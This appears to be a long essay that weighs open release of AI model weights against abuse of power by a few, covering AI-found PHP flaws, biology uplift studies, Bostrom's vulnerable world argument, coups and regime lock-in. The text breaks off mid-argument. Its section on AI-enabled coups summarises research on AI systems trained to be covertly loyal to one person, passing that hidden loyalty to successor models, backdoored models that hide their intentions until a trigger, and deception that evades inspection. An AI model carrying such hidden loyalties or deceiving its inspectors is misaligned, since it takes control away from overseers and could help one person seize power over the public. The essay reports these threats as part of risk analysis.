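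Toner accepts that AI could enable catastrophic attacks, but thinks that trying to prevent access indefinitely would be ineffective and harmful to freedom. Her reason is that any given AI capability gets cheaper over time. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Governments could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

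Toner instead proposes using the buffer to make society more resilient. For software, that could mean helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and building new AI capabilities into defensive products before attackers can use them. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

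Forecasting can lengthen the buffer because defenders can start preparing before a capability exists. If they foresee it 12 months ahead, and attackers obtain it six months after it first exists, defenders have 18 months to prepare. A countermeasure that takes 24 months would then leave them exposed for six months, rather than the 18 they would face without the forecast. Toner also supports limited delays in releasing new capabilities openly, though she rejects permanent restriction.

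*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It calls for more effort to reduce the harm from systems that do spread.

Adaptation may still fail. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. And she doesn't think adaptation will work as well against AI systems that escape human control, since people have no experience dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

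### Software and the PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. The case shows AI helping defenders find serious flaws, but also how much can go wrong between finding a flaw and protecting everyone from it.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had raised one of two critical PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's security team struggled to agree on a fix because every option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Nobody knew at the time how to use the flaw to take over a server, and the work stalled repeatedly. Researchers using AI later turned the old bug into working exploits in two weeks, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI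 says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The security company Calif reported both flaws to PHP on August 11, 2026, and the fixes came out ten weeks later, on October 21.

OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, found the same flaws in their own audits. This is some evidence for the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would help defenders, but it also means that an attacker with similar tools could probably have found the flaws during those ten weeks.

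Secrecy broke down near the end. Rumors spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The PHP Foundation also accused the company Chainguard of releasing software with the fix too early and letting attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it. Attack attempts had already begun on October 17, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

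The attacks that followed were numerous but mostly unsuccessful. By October 25, systems in the security company CrowdSec's network had received attacks from 1,187 internet addresses. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation and explained that no public exploit yet worked reliably against a standard PHP installation. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted more than 209,000 attempts on the company's sensors by October 28. Only two had succeeded, both against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable.

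*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes findings by the security company Dream that an attacker, probably Chinese, had compromised 24 firewalls. Most of the attacks happened on October 23 and 24, just after the fixes came out. Two of the firewalls appeared to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, and the attacker focused on those two. At the end of the month, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers had not used the flaws to compromise any site running WordPress, the popular website software.

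It's hard to say how much of this was due to good defense. Many operators installed the fixes quickly, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. But the flaws were also difficult to exploit, and the firewall attacker had to tailor the attack to its targets and combine it with another flaw. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction.

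The timing model suggests that the danger will last longest for old systems. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive fixes. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch. For those systems, P has no upper limit, so no realistic lag would be long enough.

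WordPress showed in July how short P can be. Its developers released fixes for a serious flaw on July 17 and turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. But some protection still depended on money. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), a company that sells WordPress firewalls gave paying customers extra protection the same day and scheduled it for free users 30 days later.

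The PHP case is better evidence that AI helps defenders than that open weights help them, because the reports credit the discovery to closed AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the firewall attack, Dream found signs that the attacker had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi and had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attacker seems to have had access to both open and closed systems, but nobody has shown how much either contributed.

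Attackers' tools are improving too, as Epoch's test with the Firefox browser showed. This makes fast repair more important, because more people will be able to exploit any flaw that stays open for months.

### Biology

Biology is Amodei's main example of a field where attack can outpace defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biosecurity already favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage.

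A better model may not make up for this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable system for predicting protein structures, which might still fail to find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions support the same conclusion. Defenders can hope to find most of the flaws in a program, but they can't prepare a separate vaccine for every possible pathogen. Treatments that work against many pathogens, or protective equipment that works against most, would come closer to covering every point of attack.

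Researchers have tested whether AI helps attackers through uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with AI than without it. In early 2024, OpenAI published a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

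Newer models had larger effects on written work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners without it on problems that can be worked on at a computer.

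Laboratory work has proved harder to improve with AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to producing viruses, using either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial can't rule out either a slight hindrance or a more than twofold improvement.

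The most likely explanation for the contrast is that a lack of practical skill still limited beginners in 2025. That is reassuring about the models of the time, but less so about later models or attackers who already have laboratory training. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The laboratory trial neither confirms nor rules out an effect of that size.

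All of these studies also measure only how much AI helps someone who might make a weapon, not how much it helps defenders by speeding up vaccine development or outbreak detection. Testing Amodei's claim of an asymmetry requires both measurements. The claim is still plausible, because clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution take time however quickly a model designs the vaccine.

The security benefit of publishing a model's weights also depends on who the defenders are. Thousands of programmers can fix software with a downloaded model, but relatively few organizations can test and produce a vaccine, and governments could identify most of them and give them access to a restricted model. That benefit is therefore probably smaller in biology than in software, and the danger is greater.

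### What a single release adds

Even where a model could help an attacker, publishing it might change little if the attacker already has something as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore propose judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Their test asks an analyst to:

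1. specify the threat, including who would attack and how;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defenses that already exist;
4. produce evidence of how much open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the test to earlier research on misuse and found that most of it could not establish how much risk open models added. For example, a study might show that a model gives dangerous biological information without checking whether a search engine gives it too. They did find considerable marginal risk in the use of open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

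A drawback of the approach is that small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose each new open model makes a certain attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before it. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, they may never find one worth stopping.

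That objection applies more to the choice of baseline than to the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues ask what risk exists without open models, so an analyst who follows their steps shouldn't use last month's release as the baseline. A regulator could also measure every model against the tools available on a fixed date.

Developers can still reply that blocking the tenth release won't remove the other nine. A developer deciding whether to release one model is right to compare it with what is already available, since the developer can't change anything else, but a regulator writing a rule for the next ten models has to estimate their combined effect and how many of them foreign developers would publish anyway.

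## Is misuse by many people more dangerous than abuse of power by a few?

A regulator who could add up the risk of ten open releases would still have to compare it with the risk that, if fewer people held powerful AI, they might turn it against everyone else. History gives more reason to fear abuse of power by a few, since governments have killed tens of millions of people and terrorists with biological weapons have killed very few. But AI could change both patterns by giving individuals abilities that only states have had and by freeing rulers from their need for other people's cooperation.

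### Putting both dangers in the same terms

The expected yearly harm from either danger depends on how many actors could cause it, how likely each is to try, how often attempts succeed and how much harm a success does. The table uses invented numbers to show that the two dangers could be equally likely for very different reasons.

| | Misuse by many | Abuse by few |
|---|---|---|
| Actors able to try | 1 million | 20 |
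| Yearly chance that each one tries | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |
| Expected attempts per year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On these numbers, each disaster would happen about once a century, so the more harmful one is the greater danger. But nobody knows most of these numbers to within a factor of ten, and changing one tenfold would make one disaster ten times as likely as the other.

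A policy can also change several of the numbers at once. For example, restricting access to a model could lower the number of possible attackers but raise the chance that a seizure of power succeeds.

### Bostrom's argument about the many

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

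Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb proved to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have tried to keep the idea secret, but other physicists would have rediscovered it. Governments could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after people had blown up several cities.

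Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

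A technology can be this dangerous without being both very easy to use and very destructive. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but that civilization would probably fall within a few years if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release. One such technology would be enough to bring down civilization, even if people managed all the others well.

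The argument also assumes that a few people would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Even if such people are extremely rare, there can still be enough of them to matter.

Suppose that one million people have access to a weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. The chance that a particular person doesn't try is 0.999999. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is:

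1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

So there is about a 63% chance of at least one attempt in a given year, even though almost everybody with access is harmless. The table shows how this probability changes with the number of people and over a longer period.

| People with access | At least one attempt in a year | At least one attempt in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
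| 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting access from ten million people to one million would still leave an attempt more likely than not each year. Cutting it to 10,000 would make one much less likely, but keeping the number that low gets harder as costs fall.

Bostrom expects that one attack would give others the idea, so attempts would come in clusters. But Amodei points out in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the people most able to build a weapon may be among the least likely to want one. He worries that AI will weaken this protection by giving an expert's ability to people who have the motive but not the skill.

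The economist Robin Hanson is more skeptical. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, bombs, germs or computers. He also warns that policies based on very unlikely disasters may go wrong, just as extreme cases make bad law. His demand for evidence is fair, but data on past damage could look flat until the first major attack succeeded. Tests of what people can do with AI, like the uplift studies in biology, may give earlier warning.

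### The poor record of biological terrorism

Few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, and none has succeeded. The Counter Extremism Project's *Bioterrorism* describes the main cases. In 1984, the Rajneeshee sect in Oregon bought salmonella from a commercial supplier and contaminated salad bars, hoping to reduce turnout in an election. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed several times to spread anthrax in Tokyo, and sought the Ebola virus in Zaire in 1992. The cult killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but with sarin, a chemical weapon. In 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American media offices and members of Congress, and five people died.

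According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had the most extensive non-state biological weapons program yet discovered. Aum and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters are the only two non-state actors known to have tried to make and spread biological weapons as an aerosol. By comparison, the hijackers of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people with knives and airliners.

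This record has two possible explanations. Few people may have tried because few want to, in which case AI may not change much. Or the work may have been too difficult, in which case AI that makes it easier could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. The cases don't show which explanation is right, though the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners suggests that practical difficulty was still a serious obstacle.

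Forty years without a mass-casualty biological attack is also limited evidence about the yearly risk. Even if the risk had been 7% a year, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of no attacks in 40 years. The record therefore makes a very high risk before AI unlikely, but it is too short to show whether the risk was 1% a year or 0.01%.

Aum's failures are not entirely reassuring either. In an issue brief on the cult, Philipp Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter it, and that the lack of consequences for earlier attempts emboldened it. He suggests that failed attacks may foreshadow more successful ones. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, a group that made ten would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure also gives the police a chance to catch the group, so Bleek recommends a strong response to early and modest attempts.

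The 2001 anthrax letters are not a clear case of misuse by many. The Counter Extremism Project describes the sender as unidentified, but the FBI concluded in 2010 that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had acted alone. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and outside scientists found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in the record came from someone with official access to the material. Restricting dangerous tools to approved institutions reduces the number of possible attackers, but people inside those institutions can still misuse them.

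### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

The case for fearing abuse of power by a few starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on other people. He needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. In 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, and his deputy also refused. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the dismissal into a public scandal.

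Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit:

1. Autonomous weapons and robots replace soldiers, so a coup no longer requires people willing to fire on their fellow citizens.
2. AI systems replace officials, which makes surveillance, censorship and the pursuit of political opponents cheaper and removes people who might object or leak information.
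3. AI systems replace workers, so a strike no longer stops the economy. A government that can tax AI companies also has less need of its citizens' prosperity, much as some oil-rich states do now.
4. The ruler replaces even the allies who helped with the coup, and no longer has to share power with anyone.

The AI systems would have to obey the person seizing power. Davidson and colleagues expect some leaders to demand this obedience openly. For example, a military might rush to deploy combat robots during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, could reasonably ask that the robots follow his orders. If their developers trained them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first, the robots might follow an illegal order.

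AI systems' loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its existing systems to build a next generation that is covertly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to its successor until the military was using some of these systems. Researchers have already trained models that hide their intentions until a certain condition occurs, but Davidson and colleagues describe the AI deception of early 2025 as basic and easy to discover. They worry that later deception will be much harder to detect, especially if the company being inspected has better AI than its inspectors.

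A small group with exclusive access to the best systems might not need any such loyalty in the army. It could use them to hack existing military robots, or to design and build new weapons in secret. It might also need to control only a small part of the military. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These coups succeeded because other forces did not intervene, and an attacker with powerful AI might be able to disable forces that would.

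There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so attempts to seize power are far more common than attempts at biological mass murder. But they have been rare in mature democracies, including those where frontier AI companies are based. Davidson and colleagues describe AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers, and they make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. Armed forces will also test the systems they buy, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve as fast as methods for hiding them.

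The small number of people who could seize power offers limited reassurance, because ordinary motives could lead them to try. Bostrom observes that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, it would not be very alarming for a handful to have that ability. It becomes alarming when the incentives to strike appeal to people with normal motives. The same seems true of seizing power. Someone who releases a pandemic virus gains nothing that most people want, while someone who successfully seizes power gains wealth, status and safety from rivals, and may sincerely believe that the country needs saving.

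Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several. They recommend that governments avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They also want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, and armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier. These recommendations support spreading power among institutions that can check one another, but don't by themselves support releasing model weights to everyone.

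### What governments have done without AI

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, though historians disagree widely about how many people governments have killed. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding combat deaths. He later raised his estimate for the century to about 262 million, largely because he began counting the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 as deliberate killing and increased his figure for deaths under colonial rule.

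Many scholars consider Rummel's totals too high. For example, he attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union. Historians who have used the Soviet archives, opened in the 1990s, have mostly put the toll of Stalin's rule at 20 million or fewer. Estimates for the Chinese famine alone range from about 15 million to 55 million.

Part of the dispute is about which deaths to count. The Nazi government's murder of about six million Jews was clearly deliberate. Deaths from famine are harder to classify when officials caused the famine through bad policy and then made it worse by continuing to seize grain. Whether officials intended the deaths may not matter much for assessing concentrated power, because rulers whom nobody can contradict may kill through error as well as malice. Even the lowest serious estimates put the total in the tens of millions.

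This record makes it hard to argue that people in control of a state would be too responsible to commit atrocities. It also shows that the need for human cooperation has been a weak safeguard, since Stalin and Hitler needed very large numbers of soldiers, police and officials and found them. If AI removed that need, rulers who couldn't have found enough willing helpers might be able to kill on that scale too.

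But the totals can't show that states are inherently more dangerous than individuals, because until now only states have had the means to kill millions. A world in which any small group could do so has no historical precedent. They also can't show what a ruler with advanced AI would do. Such a ruler might kill fewer people, because surveillance could prevent opposition from organizing, or more, because the victims' labor would no longer be worth anything to the state.

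The worst imagined attack would also be deadlier than anything in the record. Bostrom's threshold of 15% of the world's population would now mean about 1.2 billion deaths, more than four times Rummel's highest total for the twentieth century. If an attack that large is even moderately plausible, the risk of it can outweigh a long history in which governments did nearly all the killing.

Extinction would require still more to go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so some might survive and adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. The paper treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, since it could happen while people remained alive and even prosperous. Whether that would be as bad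 as extinction is a moral question. The death tolls of past regimes can't establish how permanent a seizure of power would be, which is a factual question.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of expert opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 and included 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

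The experts considered 24 risks, but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning reasonable and cost-effective efforts. Separately, all the experts could choose the three risks that concerned them most.

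| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization |
|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming relevant knowledge | 84 | 80 |
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new mitigations | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic mitigations | 12% | 11% |
| Share of all experts naming it a top-three concern | 26.8% | 23.5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks score slightly higher than power centralization on every measure, but the differences are too small to mean much. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe without new mitigations are 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

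The categories also don't match the two dangers in this debate. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes autonomous weapons and cyberattacks by governments, so some of its risk is abuse of power by a few. Saeri and colleagues defined "power centralization" as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, leading to unequal benefits and greater social inequality. That definition doesn't mention coups, such as a president ordering robots to surround the legislature, and two experts raised reasonable economic worries instead. One, explaining a rating, was worried about the growing share of the stock market held by the ten largest companies, and the other about big firms squeezing out AI start-ups.

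The high chances of catastrophe should also be treated with some caution, because a costly cyberattack could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. One expert wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks had already passed the catastrophic threshold, but gave that threshold as $20 billion a year, a fifth of the study's actual figure. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with proven accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

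Still, the results count against the idea that people who study AI risk overwhelmingly fear one danger and dismiss the other. Researchers could test this better by asking the same experts about mass-casualty attacks by non-state groups and about illegal seizures of power, using the same measure of harm for both.

### When one danger leads to the other

Misuse can also lead to abuse of power, because an attack can give a leader a reason, or an excuse, to take emergency powers. The day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag, the German parliament building, in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended basic civil liberties. The fire killed nobody, so even a fairly small attack can be politically useful to someone ready to exploit it.

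The September 11 attacks did far more damage and led to a large expansion of American surveillance, but elections continued and Congress later restricted some of the new powers. The strength of a country's institutions before an attack probably matters more than the size of the attack.

Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could fake the emergency. In one of their scenarios, a head of state uses advanced AI to carry out a devastating cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. They expect that even without an attack, governments worried about terrorists and rival states might merge AI development into a single project, which would make a later coup easier.

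The reverse effect, of repression on the number of successful attacks, is harder to judge. People who can't remove a government peacefully may turn to violence, and intrusive policing can radicalize people who would otherwise have done nothing. But a repressive state may be better at catching plotters.

This connection gives each side a reason to care about the danger that worries the other. Suppose a catastrophic attack has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and the chance that somebody seizes power is 0.1% in a year without an attack and 5% in a year with one. The total chance of a seizure is then about 0.2% a year, and attacks account for half of it. A restriction on AI that halved the chance of an attack would reduce the chance of a seizure by a quarter, if it had no other effect. But if the restriction also concentrated power enough to raise the chance of a seizure in years without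 an attack above about 0.15%, it would make a seizure more likely overall.

These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who fears tyranny most might still support some controls on dangerous capabilities. Much depends on the form of the controls. Bostrom thinks that complete protection against a cheap means of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which a would-be dictator would also want. He suggests narrower measures for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Those companies would control one dangerous tool, but they would have far less power over everyone else than the sole owner of advanced AI would.

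## Which is harder to undo, releasing a model or entrenching control?

Supporters of both approaches warn that the other side's mistake would be permanent. Nobody can recall a model after its developer publishes the weights, though most published models do little harm. Someone who controls powerful AI might become entrenched, or so secure in power that people could never remove them by ordinary political or economic means. That would always be a disaster, but holding back a model doesn't usually lead to it. The choice between these risks therefore depends on how likely each disaster is, and on whether the people who hold a model back would ever release it.

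### What remains after a release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why a developer can't reverse a release. Hosting sites can delete a model, which keeps many casual wrongdoers from getting it, but a determined person can find a copy that somebody else saved. The developer also can't make people switch to a corrected version.

Meta tried to take down the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, after they had begun to spread without its permission. A few months later, it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). Governments have somewhat more power than developers once weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

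Released weights go out of date, but their benefits may fade sooner than their dangers. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that an organization building on someone else's open models can reach a "dead end" if the developer stops publishing new ones. A model's value for hacking also fades as programmers fix the flaws it can find. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus in 2026 could give the same help in 2036, unless defenses had improved by then. A release might therefore widen access to frontier AI for a year or two while creating a biological danger that lasts much longer.

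### Why past dictatorships ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says the worst regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, but he thinks they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions of people.

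Succession changed the Soviet Union and China. Nikita Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave laborers. After Mao, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives. Caplan concludes that these systems softened because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them.

He thinks the leaders lost faith largely because they saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep this knowledge out by closing its borders, as North Korea has, but it would then learn little from the rest of the world and might fall so far behind that its neighbors could overthrow it. A totalitarian world government wouldn't face this dilemma, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it.

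Caplan estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He admits that these are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the number of independent countries matters. By his reasoning, a government that restricts AI within its own borders creates far less of this risk than a world authority that controls it everywhere, because people elsewhere can still show that there is an alternative.

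Bostrom suggested in a 2006 article that a country might use a breakthrough in a technology like AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible because he thought modern communications would stop the country from keeping a monopoly for long enough. The short lag between closed and open models supports his view so far, though a lead of a few months would matter more if AI were advancing much faster.

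Later research gives less reason to put hope in a dictator's death. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) concluded that, unlike most changes of leader, a death in office rarely opens the way to a change of regime. Of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, 87% left regimes that lasted through the following year (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016). But Caplan's argument doesn't require the regime to fall. The Communist Party governed the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin died, and most people there were much safer than they had been under him.

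Democracies that decline into autocracy often recover, but seldom after a long decline. V-Dem's *U-turns*, a 2025 brief from a Swedish institute that measures democracy, counts 99 episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. In 46% of them, democracy broke down and then returned, on average within five years of the start of the decline. No country, with the possible exception of Bolivia, returned to its former level of democracy after declining for more than ten years. Long dictatorships sometimes end, as Spain's did after Franco's death in 1975, but Spain then had to build a new democracy after nearly four decades without one.

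The recoveries may also be short-lived or incomplete. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, found that nearly 90% of the countries that returned to democracy after 1994 failed to sustain that level of democracy for five years. Officials loyal to the old government stayed in the courts and ministries, and new leaders often kept the extra powers they inherited, so removing a ruler can leave much of what he did in place.

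### What AI could change

AI might weaken each of the things that have limited past rulers, beginning with succession. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman considered this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler or institution can record its goals in digital form and keep many copies in different places. Error correction can preserve them exactly for a very long time.
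2. AI systems that hold those goals can interpret them in new situations. If a system drifts away from the goals, others can restore it from an earlier copy, which nobody can do with a human official.
3. If the institution also has overwhelming economic and military power, it can prevent rivals from arising, and no outsider is strong enough to intervene.

"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. Somebody would first have to become dominant, and developers would have to be able to reliably give AI systems the goals they intend.

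The argument answers Caplan's point about succession. He thought better surveillance would do little to prolong a regime, because the real danger came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose them and medicine that could keep a dictator alive. An AI system with the ruler's goals would make both unnecessary, since it would have no private doubts and would never die.

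Defection might also stop being a threat to a ruler. Davidson and colleagues expect that AI workers could replace even the supporters who helped the ruler take power. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, replies that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because an autocrat's enforcers can still shirk or disobey. They disagree mostly because they are considering different kinds of AI. Lian is right about systems that only watch people, but Davidson and colleagues are describing machines that could also make arrests.

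Revolt is harder to judge. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that even very accurate surveillance can't pick out future rebels, because there are so few of them. Suppose ten people in a city of one million are real threats, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must ignore most of the alarms or harass thousands of people who have done nothing, some of whom may become opponents. People also learn to avoid whatever behavior the system looks for.

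Anastasopoulos and Lian believe that better AI can't remove this problem. But their arithmetic is based on the assumption that each alarm takes a lot of work to check. If a second system, equally accurate and making independent mistakes, could easily examine each of the 10,000 people, only about 100 innocent people would still be flagged, and a third such check would leave about one. In practice the systems would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Still, advanced AI might greatly reduce the work of checking alarms.

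Cameras did not stop millions of people in Iran from joining the uprising of January 2026, but the limits of surveillance may matter little when a government can suppress an uprising by force. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that it may have killed more than 30,000 people. To do this it needed men who were willing to shoot, and a ruler with robots would not.

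### A model of the choice

Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while waiting to learn more "option value." A simple two-period model shows how it applies here.

In the first period, a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights without knowing whether the model is dangerous. If the developer publishes them, there is a chance q that the model causes irreversible harm of size D. If the developer holds them back, the public loses b, the benefit of having the model during the first period, and there is a chance r that whoever controls the model becomes entrenched, which causes harm of size E.

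By the second period, everyone knows whether the model is dangerous. A developer who waited can then publish a safe model and keep a dangerous one closed, so waiting avoids the whole expected harm, qD. Holding back is better when:

qD > b + rE

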